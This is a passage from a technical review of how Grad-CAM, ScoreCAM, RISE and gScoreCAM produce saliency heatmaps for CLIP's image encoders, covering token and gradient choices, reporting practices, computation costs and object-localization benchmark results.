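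Combining Grad-CAM maps from all layers raised its score on ViT-B/16 from 8.7 to 9.5. The supplement attributes the small gain to layers having different activation ranges, which gives some more weight than others.

### Gradients from the patches or from [CLS]

Once the tensor is fixed, Grad-CAM needs one weight per channel. Let $F_{ik}$ be the entry of channel $k$ at token $i$, with [CLS] as token 0. Wall and colleagues describe two ways to get the weight:

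$$\alpha_k^{\text{patch}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S}{\partial F_{ik}}, \qquad \alpha_k^{\text{CLS}} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial F_{0k}}$$

The first is closest to the original Grad-CAM. The second computes which changes to [CLS] would raise the score, then searches the patch tokens for the same pattern. This assumes that a channel represents much the same thing in [CLS] as in the patch tokens.

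Bousselham's team averaged over all the tokens, including [CLS]. They argue that including [CLS] makes sense because CLIP computes the similarity from it. Leaving it out lowered the score on OpenImagesV7 from 8.7 to 8.2. It also made the maps less faithful on ImageNet. When the team first removed the parts of each image that were least important according to the maps, average accuracy was 41.3 percent without [CLS] and 45.3 percent with it.

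At the output of the last block, the choice of which tokens to average the gradient over determines whether Grad-CAM produces a map at all. Averaging over the patches gives zero, and therefore no map, but the gradient at [CLS] is nonzero. Averaging over all 50 tokens of ViT-B/32 gives the [CLS] gradient divided by 50, which produces the same map as the [CLS] gradient, only fainter. That map looks like any other Grad-CAM heatmap, but it can't show influence on the score, because replacing all the final patch tokens with random numbers would leave the score unchanged. At best, it shows which patches have features that would have raised the score if they had been in [CLS].

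Lin and colleagues computed the score from the average of the final patch tokens instead of from [CLS], so that every patch contributed directly to the score. In their segmentation test on PASCAL VOC 2012, this raised the mean intersection over union from 43.8 to 58.6 percent. The gain of 14.8 points is larger than the 9.2 points they got from the softmax target and the background prompts. They suggest that [CLS] concentrates on the patches that contribute most to the meaning of the whole image, while an average treats all patches equally and so covers more of each object.

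That is a clear improvement for segmentation, but it is a weaker explanation of CLIP because it explains a score CLIP wasn't trained to produce. The [CLS] figure of 43.8 percent is a better guide to how well the softmax version of Grad-CAM locates objects when it explains CLIP's own score.

### Attention heads and the grid

Grad-CAM can also use the attention weights as maps, instead of the tokens. Each head gives [CLS] one weight for every patch, so a layer with twelve heads provides twelve small maps, and each head serves as a channel. Wall and colleagues trace one influential version to a 2021 paper by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, whose Grad-CAM baseline for vision transformers used the last attention layer. The weights that [CLS] uses in that layer do have gradients, so the map isn't blank.

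Bousselham's team also tested AttentionCAM, a related method that weights each attention head by its average gradient. On OpenImagesV7, AttentionCAM scored 5.9 with ViT-B/16 and 4.7 with ViT-L/14, while Grad-CAM on tokens scored 8.7 and 2.8. Both methods performed poorly, and neither was reliably better.

With several heads, it also matters whether the heads are summed before or after the ReLU. If one head contributes 3 to a patch and another contributes −2, summing first gives 1, while applying the ReLU to each head first removes the −2 and gives 3. Applying the ReLU first therefore keeps any patch with a positive contribution from at least one head, even if the other contributions are strongly negative. This issue doesn't arise for token tensors such as F1.

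The last step is to drop [CLS] and lay the patches out on their grid, which is 14 by 14 for ViT-B/16 and 16 by 16 for ViT-L/14. Some other vision transformers have extra tokens that belong to no patch, and according to MMClassification, the user has to account for these when reshaping.

### How papers report their choices

Wall and colleagues published an audit in August 2026 of how researchers deal with these issues. On April 17, they searched Google Scholar for papers from 2021 onward that mentioned both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. Restricting the results to two open-access conference archives and the journal *IEEE Access* left about 550 candidates. They read these by hand and found 175 that had applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a vision transformer. They then sorted those papers by the support each gave for its method.

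| Support for the method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only work on Grad-CAM for convolutional networks | 101 |
| A justification of its own, or a stated source for the transformer version | 26 |
| A citation of such a source, without saying that it used that version | 18 |
| Only a code library | 17 |
| No citation for Grad-CAM | 13 |

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 described distinct adaptations and the other 13 each reused one of these. The most popular, reused by eight papers, came from ALBEF, a model that combines image and text in additional attention layers. The ALBEF paper reported finer localization from those layers than from the image encoder alone, but CLIP has no such layers, so only the image-encoder version could be applied to CLIP.

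The audit measures how maps are reported, and a badly described map may still be good. The sample leaves out many journals and conferences, and the definitions are broad enough to include ScoreCAM and ten networks that mix convolutions with attention. Citing a code library is also more informative than the table suggests if the paper followed the library's documented example, although such libraries generally let the user choose the layer.

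To show how much the unreported choices can matter, Wall and colleagues ran a single ViT-B/16 on a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier and drew the maps for every block. They put the number of plausible maps at well over 100. Twelve blocks, six tensors and two ways of weighting the channels give 144 maps, and the plain attention from [CLS] in each block adds 12.

Some of the maps concentrated on the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and a few looked almost inverted, with the background bright and the dog dark. The maps from the last block were nearly blank when the weights came from the patches. Middle blocks often gave more plausible maps than the last one, which is consistent with Bousselham's search, where layer 8 did best.

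This network was an ImageNet classifier, not CLIP, and the examples show only one image. The blank maps also occur in CLIP, because both networks use only [CLS] for their output. How often CLIP's maps come out inverted would have to be measured separately.

Because Grad-CAM has several versions on a vision transformer, a new method that beats "Grad-CAM" has beaten only one of them. Zhao's team compared Grad-ECLIP with Grad-CAM on the penultimate block. Bousselham's team compared LeGrad with Grad-CAM on the best layer they could find, which is a fairer test of what Grad-CAM can do.

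### A map that should have been blank

In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) used Grad-CAM to study why CLIP confuses which properties belong to which objects. According to their method section, they recorded activations and gradients at the final MLP layer of ViT-L/14's image encoder and averaged the gradients over spatial positions to get the channel weights. They describe the target as a probability in one part of that section and as a similarity score in another.

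Taken literally, this procedure always produces a blank heatmap. The final MLP works on each token separately, and CLIP discards its outputs for the patches. All 256 patches therefore have zero gradient in that MLP, whether the target is a probability or a cosine.

The published maps aren't blank, so the code must have done something that the description omits or gets wrong. For "a green circle", the map highlights a green circle. For "a green square", with no green square in the image, it highlights a red square and the green circle. For "a dog", it concentrates on the animal's snout, paws and face. The code may have included [CLS] in the average, in which case the maps show how much each patch resembles a useful [CLS] update, not how much it influenced the score. Or it may have recorded an earlier layer, in which case the maps could be ordinary Grad-CAM. The description mentions "a chosen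 layer", which would fit this second explanation.

Wall and colleagues count this paper among the 13 distinct adaptations but note that it doesn't fully specify where the activations come from. They think the most likely source is the tokens before the attention layer. If they are right, the paper's text names the wrong layer. Anyone with the code could settle this by adding one line of code to print the gradients at the patch positions.

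Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues treat the maps as evidence about CLIP. They interpret the "green square" map as a binding failure, meaning that the model detects the color and the shape but doesn't connect them to the same object. Their analysis of individual neurons doesn't depend on the maps, but it includes a warning that also applies to them: attention moves information between tokens, so activity at a patch in a late layer may concern something elsewhere in the image.

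Even a correct Grad-CAM map would be weak evidence for a binding failure. A red square and a green circle each match part of "a green square", and a partial match could still raise the score of a model that binds properties correctly. Grad-CAM keeps whatever raises the score, and the usual rescaling makes the map's highest point bright even when the score is low. A more direct test would compare CLIP's scores for "a green square" on images that contain one and on images that contain only a red square and a green circle.

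## ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM: weighting channels by scoring masked images

A gradient estimates how a tiny change in a channel would affect the score. Instead of using this estimate, ScoreCAM hides everything in the image except the area where a channel is active, runs the network on what is left, and bases the channel's weight on the resulting score. A single heatmap takes more than 3,000 runs on CLIP's RN50x16. gScoreCAM uses gradients to pick about a tenth of the channels and tests only those.

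### Using channels as masks

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) developed *Score-CAM* for ordinary image classifiers because they distrusted gradients as a measure of a channel's importance. Gradients can be noisy, and they can vanish where a network's response has leveled off, even if the feature matters. They also found channels whose Grad-CAM weights were in the wrong order. In one example, three channels had weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. When they showed the network only the area each channel highlighted, the channel with the highest weight, which picked out the head, raised the target score the least.

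ScoreCAM works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and store the channels of the last convolutional layer.
2. Enlarge each channel to the size of the image by interpolation.
3. Rescale each enlarged channel so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. This is the mask $M_k$.
4. Multiply the image by each mask, pixel by pixel. Pixels under a 1 stay as they are, pixels under a 0 disappear, and the rest fade.
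5. Run the network on every masked image, and subtract the score of a baseline image in which nothing is visible.
6. Put the results through a softmax over the channels to get the channel weights.
7. Add up the original channels with these weights, and set negative values to zero.

If $f$ is the target score, $I$ the image, $I_b$ the baseline image and $\odot$ pixel-by-pixel multiplication, then steps 5 and 6 are

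$$C_k = f(I \odot M_k) - f(I_b), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{\exp(C_k)}{\sum_j \exp(C_j)}$$

This softmax is taken over channels, unlike the softmax over competing texts that Lin and colleagues used as a target for Grad-CAM.

Wang's team standardized the image's colors before masking it, so hidden areas turn medium gray instead of black. After the rescaling in step 3, a channel that peaks at 0.01 gives a mask as bright as one that peaks at 10. The final sum uses the original activations, though, so a very weak channel adds little to the heatmap even if its masked image scores well. A channel that is inactive everywhere has no range to rescale, so the code has to handle it separately.

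Softmax weights are always positive, and the activations of a ResNet's last layer can't be negative, so the ReLU in step 7 has nothing to remove. The map therefore can't go blank, as a Grad-CAM map can when negative weights outweigh the positive ones. The drawback is that ScoreCAM can't subtract a channel that responds to something that counts against the text. It can only give that channel a weight close to zero.

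A channel gets a high weight if the image keeps much of its score when only the channel's area is visible, even if that area fits the object loosely. A channel that is active almost everywhere leaves almost the whole image visible, so the masked image keeps most of its score whatever the text. This may be why ScoreCAM's heatmaps tend to cover large areas, as Chen and colleagues observe.

Wang and colleagues tested ScoreCAM by computing heatmaps for 2,000 ImageNet photographs with the VGG-16 classifier. They set half of the pixels in each heatmap to zero, multiplied the photograph by the result and ran the classifier again. The class score fell by 31.5 percent on average with ScoreCAM and by 47.8 percent with Grad-CAM. It rose for 30.6 percent of the images with ScoreCAM and for 19.6 percent with Grad-CAM. The lead is large, but one would expect ScoreCAM to do well because the test closely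 resembles the way it finds its weights. In both, a region counts for more if it keeps the score high when the rest of the image is dark.

### The version for CLIP

Chen and colleagues give a shorter formula when they apply ScoreCAM to CLIP. With $U(A^k)$ for the enlarged channel, it is

$$L = \sum_k A^k \,\text{softmax}_k\big(f(I \odot U(A^k))\big)$$

The formula omits both the baseline and the rescaling of the masks. Leaving out the baseline changes nothing, because subtracting the same number $b$ from every score cancels in the softmax:

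$$\frac{\exp(s_k - b)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j - b)} = \frac{\exp(-b)\exp(s_k)}{\exp(-b)\sum_j \exp(s_j)} = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

Chen's team counts 3,073 forward passes for ScoreCAM on RN50x16. One pass produces the channels and the other 3,072 score the masked images, so the count doesn't include a baseline pass.

The baseline would matter without the softmax. The formal definition in *Score-CAM* uses $C_k$ itself as the channel weight, and only the algorithm adds the softmax. Suppose three masked images have cosines of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, and the baseline image has 0.18. The weights under the formal definition are 0.02, 0.07 and 0.12, so the third channel counts six times as much as the first. If the baseline's cosine were 0.22, the first channel's weight would be −0.02.

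Leaving out the rescaling would be more serious. An activation of 5 would multiply the pixel values by five, and a channel that never exceeded 0.1 would leave an almost uniformly gray image. The omission is probably shorthand, since Chen and colleagues based their code on PyTorchCAM, a public library of CAM methods whose version of ScoreCAM rescales every mask to the range from 0 to 1.

### Random masks in RISE

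Two years before ScoreCAM, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, had explained image classifiers by scoring masked images, but with random masks. They start from a coarse grid whose cells are 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise, enlarge it smoothly to more than the size of the image, and crop it at a random offset. They don't switch individual pixels on and off, because small pixel changes can cause erratic jumps in the score and because the number of possible masks would be enormous. With $N$ masks $M_i$, the value of the heatmap at pixel $x$ is

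$$R(x) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M(x)]\,N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(x)$$

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that this estimates the average score over all masks that leave the pixel visible, if we ignore the smoothing of the masks. In one of Petsiuk's examples, a classifier detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" showed that it had mistaken the black sheep for a cow.

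RISE needs only the network's input and output, so it can run on any of CLIP's encoders without the user having to choose a layer or token. It can also highlight a region that no single channel represents. ScoreCAM adds up the network's own channels, so its heatmaps can only combine shapes already in those channels. But the channels often follow the outlines of things in the image, which random masks seldom do, so RISE needs many masks. Chen and colleagues ran it with 8,001 forward passes per heatmap.

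Even that many masks leave some noise. If each of 8,000 masks shows half of the image, a pixel is visible in 4,000 of them on average, but the count typically varies by about 45 in either direction. RISE divides by the expected count, so chance alone shifts the pixel's value by about 1 percent, or 0.0025 when the cosines are around 0.25. A region that raises the average cosine by 0.01 would stand out from this noise, but not by a wide margin.

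With any masking method, the mask itself can add something to the image. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval visible region for a balloon. ScoreCAM's masks have soft edges, which should help, but a masked image can still score highly because of the mask's shape.

### The gScoreCAM algorithm

Chen and colleagues left out most of the channels because ScoreCAM was slow and because they thought using every channel made the heatmaps noisy. They attributed the noise to CLIP's channels responding to many different details of an image, including written words. In their tennis example, ScoreCAM's heatmap for the racket also covers the court, and the box drawn from it misses the racket completely. With 300 channels, the new box's intersection over union with the true box was 0.649.

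gScoreCAM has five steps:

1. Run CLIP on the image and the text, and store the channels of the chosen layer.
2. Backpropagate from the score to get the gradient of each channel.
3. Average each channel's gradient over the grid, and keep the $k$ channels with the highest averages. The usual choice is $k = 300$.
4. Use these channels as masks, and run CLIP on the $k$ masked images.
5. Weight the $k$ channels by their scores, as in ScoreCAM, and add them up.

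The average in step 3 is the Grad-CAM weight, which gScoreCAM uses only to rank the channels. About 47 percent of Grad-CAM's weights are negative, so about 1,600 of the 3,072 channels have positive weights in a typical image, and the top 300 will normally all be positive.

*FD-CAM* (2022) describes a method for convolutional classifiers that combines gradient-based channel weights with score-based ones. It gets the scores by switching groups of similar channels on or off inside the network instead of masking the image. Grouping makes sense because switching off one channel may barely change the score if other channels carry the same information.

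gScoreCAM saves less time than the number of channels would suggest. Chen and colleagues timed the methods on one Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card, averaging over 200 samples. All the figures here are for RN50x16.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Seconds per heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 0.21 |
| gScoreCAM | 301 | 1 | 7.40 |
| ScoreCAM | 3,073 | 0 | 55.75 |
| RISE | 8,001 | 0 | 166.57 |

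gScoreCAM needs about a tenth of ScoreCAM's forward passes but takes 13 percent of the time, which makes it 7.5 times as fast. The backward pass can't explain the difference, since Grad-CAM does one forward and one backward pass in 0.21 seconds. At ScoreCAM's rate of 18 milliseconds per pass, 301 passes would take about 5.5 seconds, so nearly 2 seconds go to something else.

A 7-second wait is acceptable for a single picture. For 10,000 image-text pairs on the same card, Grad-CAM would need about 35 minutes, gScoreCAM almost 21 hours and ScoreCAM six and a half days. gScoreCAM's speed advantage over ScoreCAM grows with the size of the encoder. In CLIP's largest ResNet, RN50x64, ScoreCAM has to test all 4,096 channels of the last layer, while gScoreCAM can still test only 300.

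Replicate's *gscorecam-clip-analyzer*, a public demo, uses RN50x16 and 300 channels by default. Users can choose any number of channels from 1 to 3,072, or turn the selection off to use all of them, as ScoreCAM does.

The algorithm also runs on the penultimate block of CLIP's vision transformers, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't generalize well to them. One possible reason is that token entries can be negative. Suppose a channel is −3 on a dog and 1 everywhere else. Rescaling turns these values into 0 and 1, so the mask hides the dog and shows the background. Grad-CAM can still use such a channel by giving it a negative weight, but ScoreCAM can't, and gScoreCAM will usually drop the channel before scoring it.

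### Cosines or logits in the softmax

The softmax over channels depends heavily on the scale of the scores. If three masked images have cosines of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, the softmax gives their channels weights of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35, so the heatmap is close to a plain average of the channels. CLIP's logits for the same images are 20, 25 and 30, which give the third channel more than 99 percent of the weight.

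With logits, a channel gets 2.7 times the weight of another if its masked image has a cosine 0.01 higher, and 148 times the weight if the cosine is 0.05 higher. If one channel leads the others by 0.05, the heatmap shows almost nothing but that channel.

Chen and colleagues write only of "CLIP scores", which could mean either cosine similarities or logits. The scores are probably logits, because the PyTorchCAM software applies the softmax to the model's output, and the standard call to OpenAI's CLIP returns cosines times 100.

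Stronger evidence is that Grad-CAM's positive weights were barely better than equal weights at favoring channels that overlap the object. The team computed each channel's intersection over union with the labeled object at thresholds from 0 to 0.95 and took the area under the resulting curve. They then averaged these areas using each method's channel weights.

| Channel weights | Weighted average overlap |
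|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0357 |
| Equal for all channels | 0.0380 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0390 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.0421 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.0881 |
| gScoreCAM | 0.0936 |

Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM are variants of Grad-CAM that combine the gradients differently. None of the three gradient methods does much better than equal weights, while ScoreCAM's average is 2.3 times as high.

Raw cosines could hardly produce such a large difference. If the scores of an image's $N$ masked versions all lie within a range of width $\Delta$, then

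$$\alpha_k = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)} \le \frac{\exp(\Delta)}{N}$$

No channel can get more than $\exp(\Delta)$ times its equal share, so the weighted average can't be more than $\exp(\Delta)$ times the plain average. A ratio of 2.3 between the two averages requires a range $\Delta$ of at least 0.84 for some of the images. CLIP's cosines don't normally vary that much. In the example from OpenAI's documentation, the cosines for the right text and a wrong one differ by only about 0.055. In logits, a range of 0.84 corresponds to a cosine difference of less than 0.01, so ScoreCAM's result almost certainly comes from logits.

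Anyone who reimplements the method should check that the code multiplies the cosines by 100 before the softmax. Code that uses the cosines of the normalized embeddings without this scaling would run without an error but produce almost the same heatmap for every text.

The test shows that masked scoring favors channels that overlap the object, while gradients barely favor them. According to Chen and colleagues, the intersection over union with the target is 0.145 for a random channel and 0.76 for the best one, about five times as high. gScoreCAM's weights are only about two and a half times as good as equal weights. The gap is only a rough guide to how much the weights could still improve, because the two comparisons use different measures of overlap and finding the best channel requires knowing where the object is.

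The weighted average also measures each channel separately, while a heatmap adds them up. Suppose one channel covers the front half of a bus and another covers the back half, so each has an intersection over union of 0.5. A method that gave both channels equal weight would cover the whole bus, but the weighted average would not reflect that. The test also doesn't measure faithfulness, since a channel can overlap the labeled object without contributing much to the CLIP score.

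### How many channels, and which ones

Chen and colleagues varied $k$ and also tried 300 random channels. They drew a box from each heatmap and compared it with the true box. Higher figures are better, and the two columns use slightly different scoring rules.

| Channels used | COCO | ImageNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the highest gradients | 15.72 | 49.83 |
| 100 | 19.25 | 54.97 |
| 200 | 20.50 | 53.75 |
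| 300 | 20.83 | 56.61 |
| 400 | 20.89 | 56.60 |
| 500 | 20.89 | 57.38 |
| 600 | 20.89 | 56.55 |
| 300 at random | 18.55 | 55.12 |

On COCO, accuracy rises steeply up to 200 channels and then levels off. Chen's team chose 300 because 500 did only slightly better and took longer. They picked the number using the same datasets as for their main results, which can make a method look better than it is, but the COCO curve is so flat from 200 upward that any choice in that range would have led to much the same conclusion.

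gScoreCAM keeps most of its improvement over Grad-CAM when its channels are chosen at random instead of by gradient. On COCO, Grad-CAM, which uses all the channels but no masked images, reached 11.59. Scoring 300 random channels raised this to 18.55, and choosing the channels by gradient added another 2.28 points, so random channels gave about three quarters of the total improvement. On ImageNet-v2 they gave more than nine tenths of it, raising the result from 38.90 to 55.12.

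This suggests that masked scoring accounts for most of the improvement over Grad-CAM, but the comparison changes several things at once. Masked scoring also makes every weight positive and, with logits, concentrates the map on a few channels. A heatmap made from the 300 channels with the highest gradients, all weighted equally, would help separate these effects. If it did nearly as well as gScoreCAM, the masked images would be largely unnecessary. Chen's team doesn't report such a test. They also give only one figure for the random channels, so it's unclear how much the result depends on which channels were drawn.

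The logits help explain why random channels work so well. A few high-scoring channels get nearly all the weight, so a random selection only has to include some of them. If 50 of the 3,072 channels fit the object well, a random 300 will contain about five of them on average and will miss all 50 less than 1 percent of the time. If only 10 channels fit, it will miss them all about 36 percent of the time. Choosing channels by gradient should therefore help most with objects that few channels represent. That would fit the larger benefit on COCO, where objects are often small parts of a busy scene, though nobody has counted how many channels fit each object.

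Ranking channels by gradient also saves time. On COCO, the 100 channels with the highest gradients did slightly better than 300 random ones, with a third of the computation. But the ranking is far from perfect, since the top 20 channels did worse than the 300 random ones.

Chen and colleagues compared three ways of reducing a channel's gradient to one number for the ranking, again with 300 channels.

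| Ranking | COCO | ImageNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 20.83 | 56.61 |
| Highest absolute value | 20.62 | 56.46 |
| Average absolute value | 20.35 | 54.57 |

The plain average did best by a small margin. Taking absolute values admits channels with strongly negative gradients, which take up places in the top 300. Masked scoring can then correct for some of these channels by giving them low weights. On ImageNet-v2, the average absolute value did half a point worse than random selection, but that difference means little because accuracy there fell by more than a point when $k$ rose from 100 to 200.

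Averaging can also rank a channel low when it strongly supports the text in only one cell. Ranking by the highest absolute value would keep such a channel, but was no more accurate than the plain average. Either averaging loses few useful channels, or other channels can take their place.

### Noise in the heatmaps

Chen and colleagues measured noise in the heatmaps by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring cells. gScoreCAM's heatmaps were slightly less noisy than ScoreCAM's, averaging 1,301 against 1,363. Both averages are higher than Grad-CAM's but lower than the figure for equal weights. Total variation differs a lot between heatmaps, with standard deviations of 422 for gScoreCAM and 391 for ScoreCAM. If both followed a bell curve, a random gScoreCAM heatmap would have a lower total variation than a random ScoreCAM heatmap only about 54 percent of the time.

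A channel whose masked image gets a low logit already has almost no weight in ScoreCAM, so dropping it does little to make the map cleaner. gScoreCAM can therefore differ noticeably from ScoreCAM only when it drops channels that score well despite their low gradients. These could include channels that are active nearly everywhere, since their masks hide little of the image.

A heatmap can have low total variation and still be wrong. A bright block of 4 by 4 cells on a dark background has the same total variation as four single bright cells scattered over the grid, because both have 16 edges between bright and dark cells. Yet the first looks like an object and the second like noise. Chen's team doesn't treat low noise as proof of good localization. Grad-CAM's maps have the least noise, but its boxes are right only about half as often as gScoreCAM's on COCO.

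## How well gScoreCAM and other channel-weighted maps locate objects

Chen and colleagues tested gScoreCAM by drawing a box from each heatmap and checking whether it matched the box a person had drawn around the object. On everyday photographs, about one box in five matched, about the same rate as ScoreCAM's.

### Datasets and prompts

The team used three sets of photographs. ImageNet-v2 has 10,000 images, ten for each of a thousand classes, and most of them show one main object near the middle. COCO has 80 classes, and its images often contain many objects, which cover only 4.9 percent of the image on average. PartImageNet has 4,598 test images and labels parts of objects, such as a bird's head, wings and tail.

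The prompts were bare class names, without "a photo of". For PartImageNet, the team added the name of the part, as in "bird wing".

Chen's team says COCO's 2017 validation set has 50,000 images, but it has 5,000. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2024) also give 5,000 in *DecomCAM*, which reuses the benchmark to test a later method. The extra zero is almost certainly a mistake, since Chen's breakdown by object size includes only 14,631 cases. For 5,000 images, that is about three cases per image, which suggests one for each class in an image.

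### From a heatmap to a score

On COCO and PartImageNet, the team converted heatmaps to boxes with Otsu's method, which picks a brightness threshold without knowing where the object is. For each possible threshold, let $w_1$ be the share of pixels above it and $\mu_1$ their average brightness, and let $w_0$ and $\mu_0$ be the same for the pixels below. Otsu's method chooses the threshold that maximizes

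$$w_0\, w_1\, (\mu_1 - \mu_0)^2$$

Suppose a tennis racket takes up 10 percent of a heatmap with a brightness of 1, the court takes up 20 percent with a brightness of 0.5, and the rest is 0. Otsu's method picks the threshold with the highest between-class variance, which is 0.093 for a threshold below the court's brightness and 0.071 for one above it. It therefore keeps the court, and the box is far too big. If the court's brightness were 0.3, the variances would be 0.060 and 0.078, and the box would fit the racket. A map can therefore fail because the surroundings are moderately bright, even if the object is the brightest part.

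According to the appendix of *gScoreCAM*, the code enlarges the heatmap to the size of the image, applies the threshold, draws a box around each bright region and keeps the largest box. The main paper instead describes a box around the region with the largest area. The two boxes can differ, because a thin diagonal streak may need a bigger box than a compact blob that contains more pixels.

BoxAcc is the share of cases in which this box overlaps the true one well enough. With $h_m$ for the heatmap and $B_m$ for the true box in case $m$,

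$$\text{BoxAcc} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{IoU}(\text{box}(h_m), B_m) \ge 0.5\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the intersection over union (IoU) is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A predicted box that contains the whole object but has more than twice the area of the true box counts as a miss.

ImageNet-v2 has its own metric, MaxBoxAccV2, which comes from Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*. It tries a range of brightness thresholds $\tau$, keeps the most accurate one for each method, and averages over three levels of strictness:

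$$\text{MaxBoxAccV2} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{\delta \in \{0.3,\,0.5,\,0.7\}} \max_\tau\, \text{BoxAcc}(\tau, \delta)$$

Chen's team gives the formula with one box per heatmap. In the original definition, a heatmap can produce several boxes, and the best match counts. The team probably used the original, since they report using its default settings. Both versions are more lenient than BoxAcc with Otsu's method because they use the true boxes to choose the threshold, so scores on ImageNet-v2 are not comparable with those on the other two datasets.

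### Results on the ResNets

The table gives the scores, in percent, for two of CLIP's ResNets. gScoreCAM used 300 channels throughout, a number the team had chosen using two of these datasets.

| Method | COCO, RN50x16 | PartImageNet, RN50x16 | ImageNet-v2, RN50x16 | COCO, RN50x4 | PartImageNet, RN50x4 | ImageNet-v2, RN50x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gScoreCAM | 20.83 | 16.34 | 56.61 | 22.17 | 16.22 | 58.76 |
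| ScoreCAM | 20.43 | 15.76 | 57.78 | 21.31 | 15.39 | 57.99 |
| GroupCAM | 13.06 | 6.16 | 50.85 | 1.29 | 3.01 | 22.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 11.59 | 10.91 | 38.90 | 9.86 | 9.60 | 32.61 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 9.68 | 6.57 | 44.15 | 10.68 | 8.00 | 46.23 |
| LayerCAM | 9.19 | 12.42 | 43.70 | 9.87 | 13.36 | 47.01 |
| RISE | 7.26 | 8.69 | 41.39 | – | – | – |
| XGrad-CAM | 5.60 | 2.93 | 24.24 | 6.11 | 5.01 | 18.94 |

ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM clearly outperform the other methods on every dataset with both encoders, but their scores are close to each other. On COCO with RN50x16, gScoreCAM leads by 0.4 points, while the sampling error of each score is about 0.3 points. The lead also depends on how the boxes are drawn. When Chen and colleagues replaced Otsu's method with one threshold for each CAM method, tuned on training images, ScoreCAM scored 20.74 and gScoreCAM 20.27. They consider the threshold's effect trivial.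 It is small compared with the gap between gScoreCAM and Grad-CAM, but it changes the ranking of the top two. On RN50x4, gScoreCAM leads in all three comparisons, by less than a point each time. Its main advantage over ScoreCAM is speed. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of such methods, also says that gScoreCAM keeps ScoreCAM's localization quality with much less computation.

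RISE, which scores thousands of randomly masked images, does worse than Grad-CAM on COCO. The shape of the masks evidently matters a great deal.

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over positions, while LayerCAM multiplies each activation by its own derivative when that derivative is positive. LayerCAM did better on ImageNet-v2 and PartImageNet but not on COCO with RN50x16, where it scored 9.19 and Grad-CAM scored 11.59. The averaging is therefore probably not Grad-CAM's only problem.

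Some of the figures are doubtful:

- **GroupCAM**, which combines channels into a small number of masks, scores 13.06 on COCO in the main paper but 4.52 in the appendix, under what should be the same conditions. The higher figure makes it the third-best method on RN50x16 and the lower one makes it the worst. Its score of 1.29 on RN50x4 suggests that something may have gone wrong with the implementation.
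- **XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM++** trade places on PartImageNet. One table in the paper gives them 2.93 and 6.57 with RN50x16, as above, and another gives them 6.57 and 2.93. The order above is more likely, since Grad-CAM++ also leads on RN50x4 and in a later run by Yang and colleagues.
- **ScoreCAM** scores 15.76 on PartImageNet in one table and 15.67 in the other, which changes nothing.

None of this affects the comparison between Grad-CAM, ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM.

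### A bright spot in the middle of the image

Scores on ImageNet-v2 are much higher than on COCO, but a heatmap that ignores the image can reach most of the ImageNet-v2 score. Choe and colleagues tested a centered Gaussian, a bright spot in the center that fades evenly in all directions. Thresholding it gives the same centered box for every photograph, which does well because photographers tend to put the main object in the middle.

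Chen and colleagues cite a score of 52.5 percent for this baseline when they discuss ImageNet-v2. But Choe's team measured that score on photographs from the original ImageNet, using only an IoU threshold of 0.5. The journal version of their study, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), gives 48.9 percent under MaxBoxAccV2, which is the fairer comparison. The baseline's score on ImageNet-v2 could differ somewhat.

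If a fixed spot scores close to 48.9, gScoreCAM's 56.61 is only about 8 points better, and Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and RISE all do worse than the spot on RN50x16. The original CAM averaged 62.4 percent on three classifiers that Choe's team trained on ImageNet's classes. Little more than 13 points therefore separate useless maps from good ones, and gScoreCAM falls somewhat past the middle of that range.

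COCO is more informative. Chen's team doesn't report how often a box around the whole image would be correct on it, but their counts of objects by size give a rough estimate. Such a box is correct only if the object's box fills at least half the image, which seems to be true in between 1.4 and 5.6 percent of the COCO cases. gScoreCAM's 20.83 percent is well above this baseline, while XGrad-CAM's 5.60 percent may not be.

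### Crowded scenes and small objects

To find out why gScoreCAM was slightly behind ScoreCAM on ImageNet-v2 but slightly ahead on the other two datasets, Chen and colleagues grouped COCO images into those with 1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 9 classes. They added labels from LVIS, which annotates COCO images in more detail, and kept only images with one object per class.

Every method's boxes overlapped the objects less as the number of classes rose, and gScoreCAM's overlap fell the least. With four or more classes, its median IoU was about 0.03 higher than ScoreCAM's and 0.07 to 0.10 higher than those of Grad-CAM and HilaCAM, a method for transformers that combines attention maps from several layers. The team thinks this explains the COCO result, since about 61 percent of the validation images contain more than three objects.

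They also grouped objects by size. gScoreCAM had the highest IoU for objects that cover less than a third of the image, and ScoreCAM did better than gScoreCAM for those that cover more than two thirds. But the "small" group includes 94 percent of the COCO cases and 89 percent of the PartImageNet cases, so gScoreCAM's better result on small objects is almost the same finding as its better result on COCO. The two breakdowns also overlap, because objects in crowded scenes tend to be smaller.

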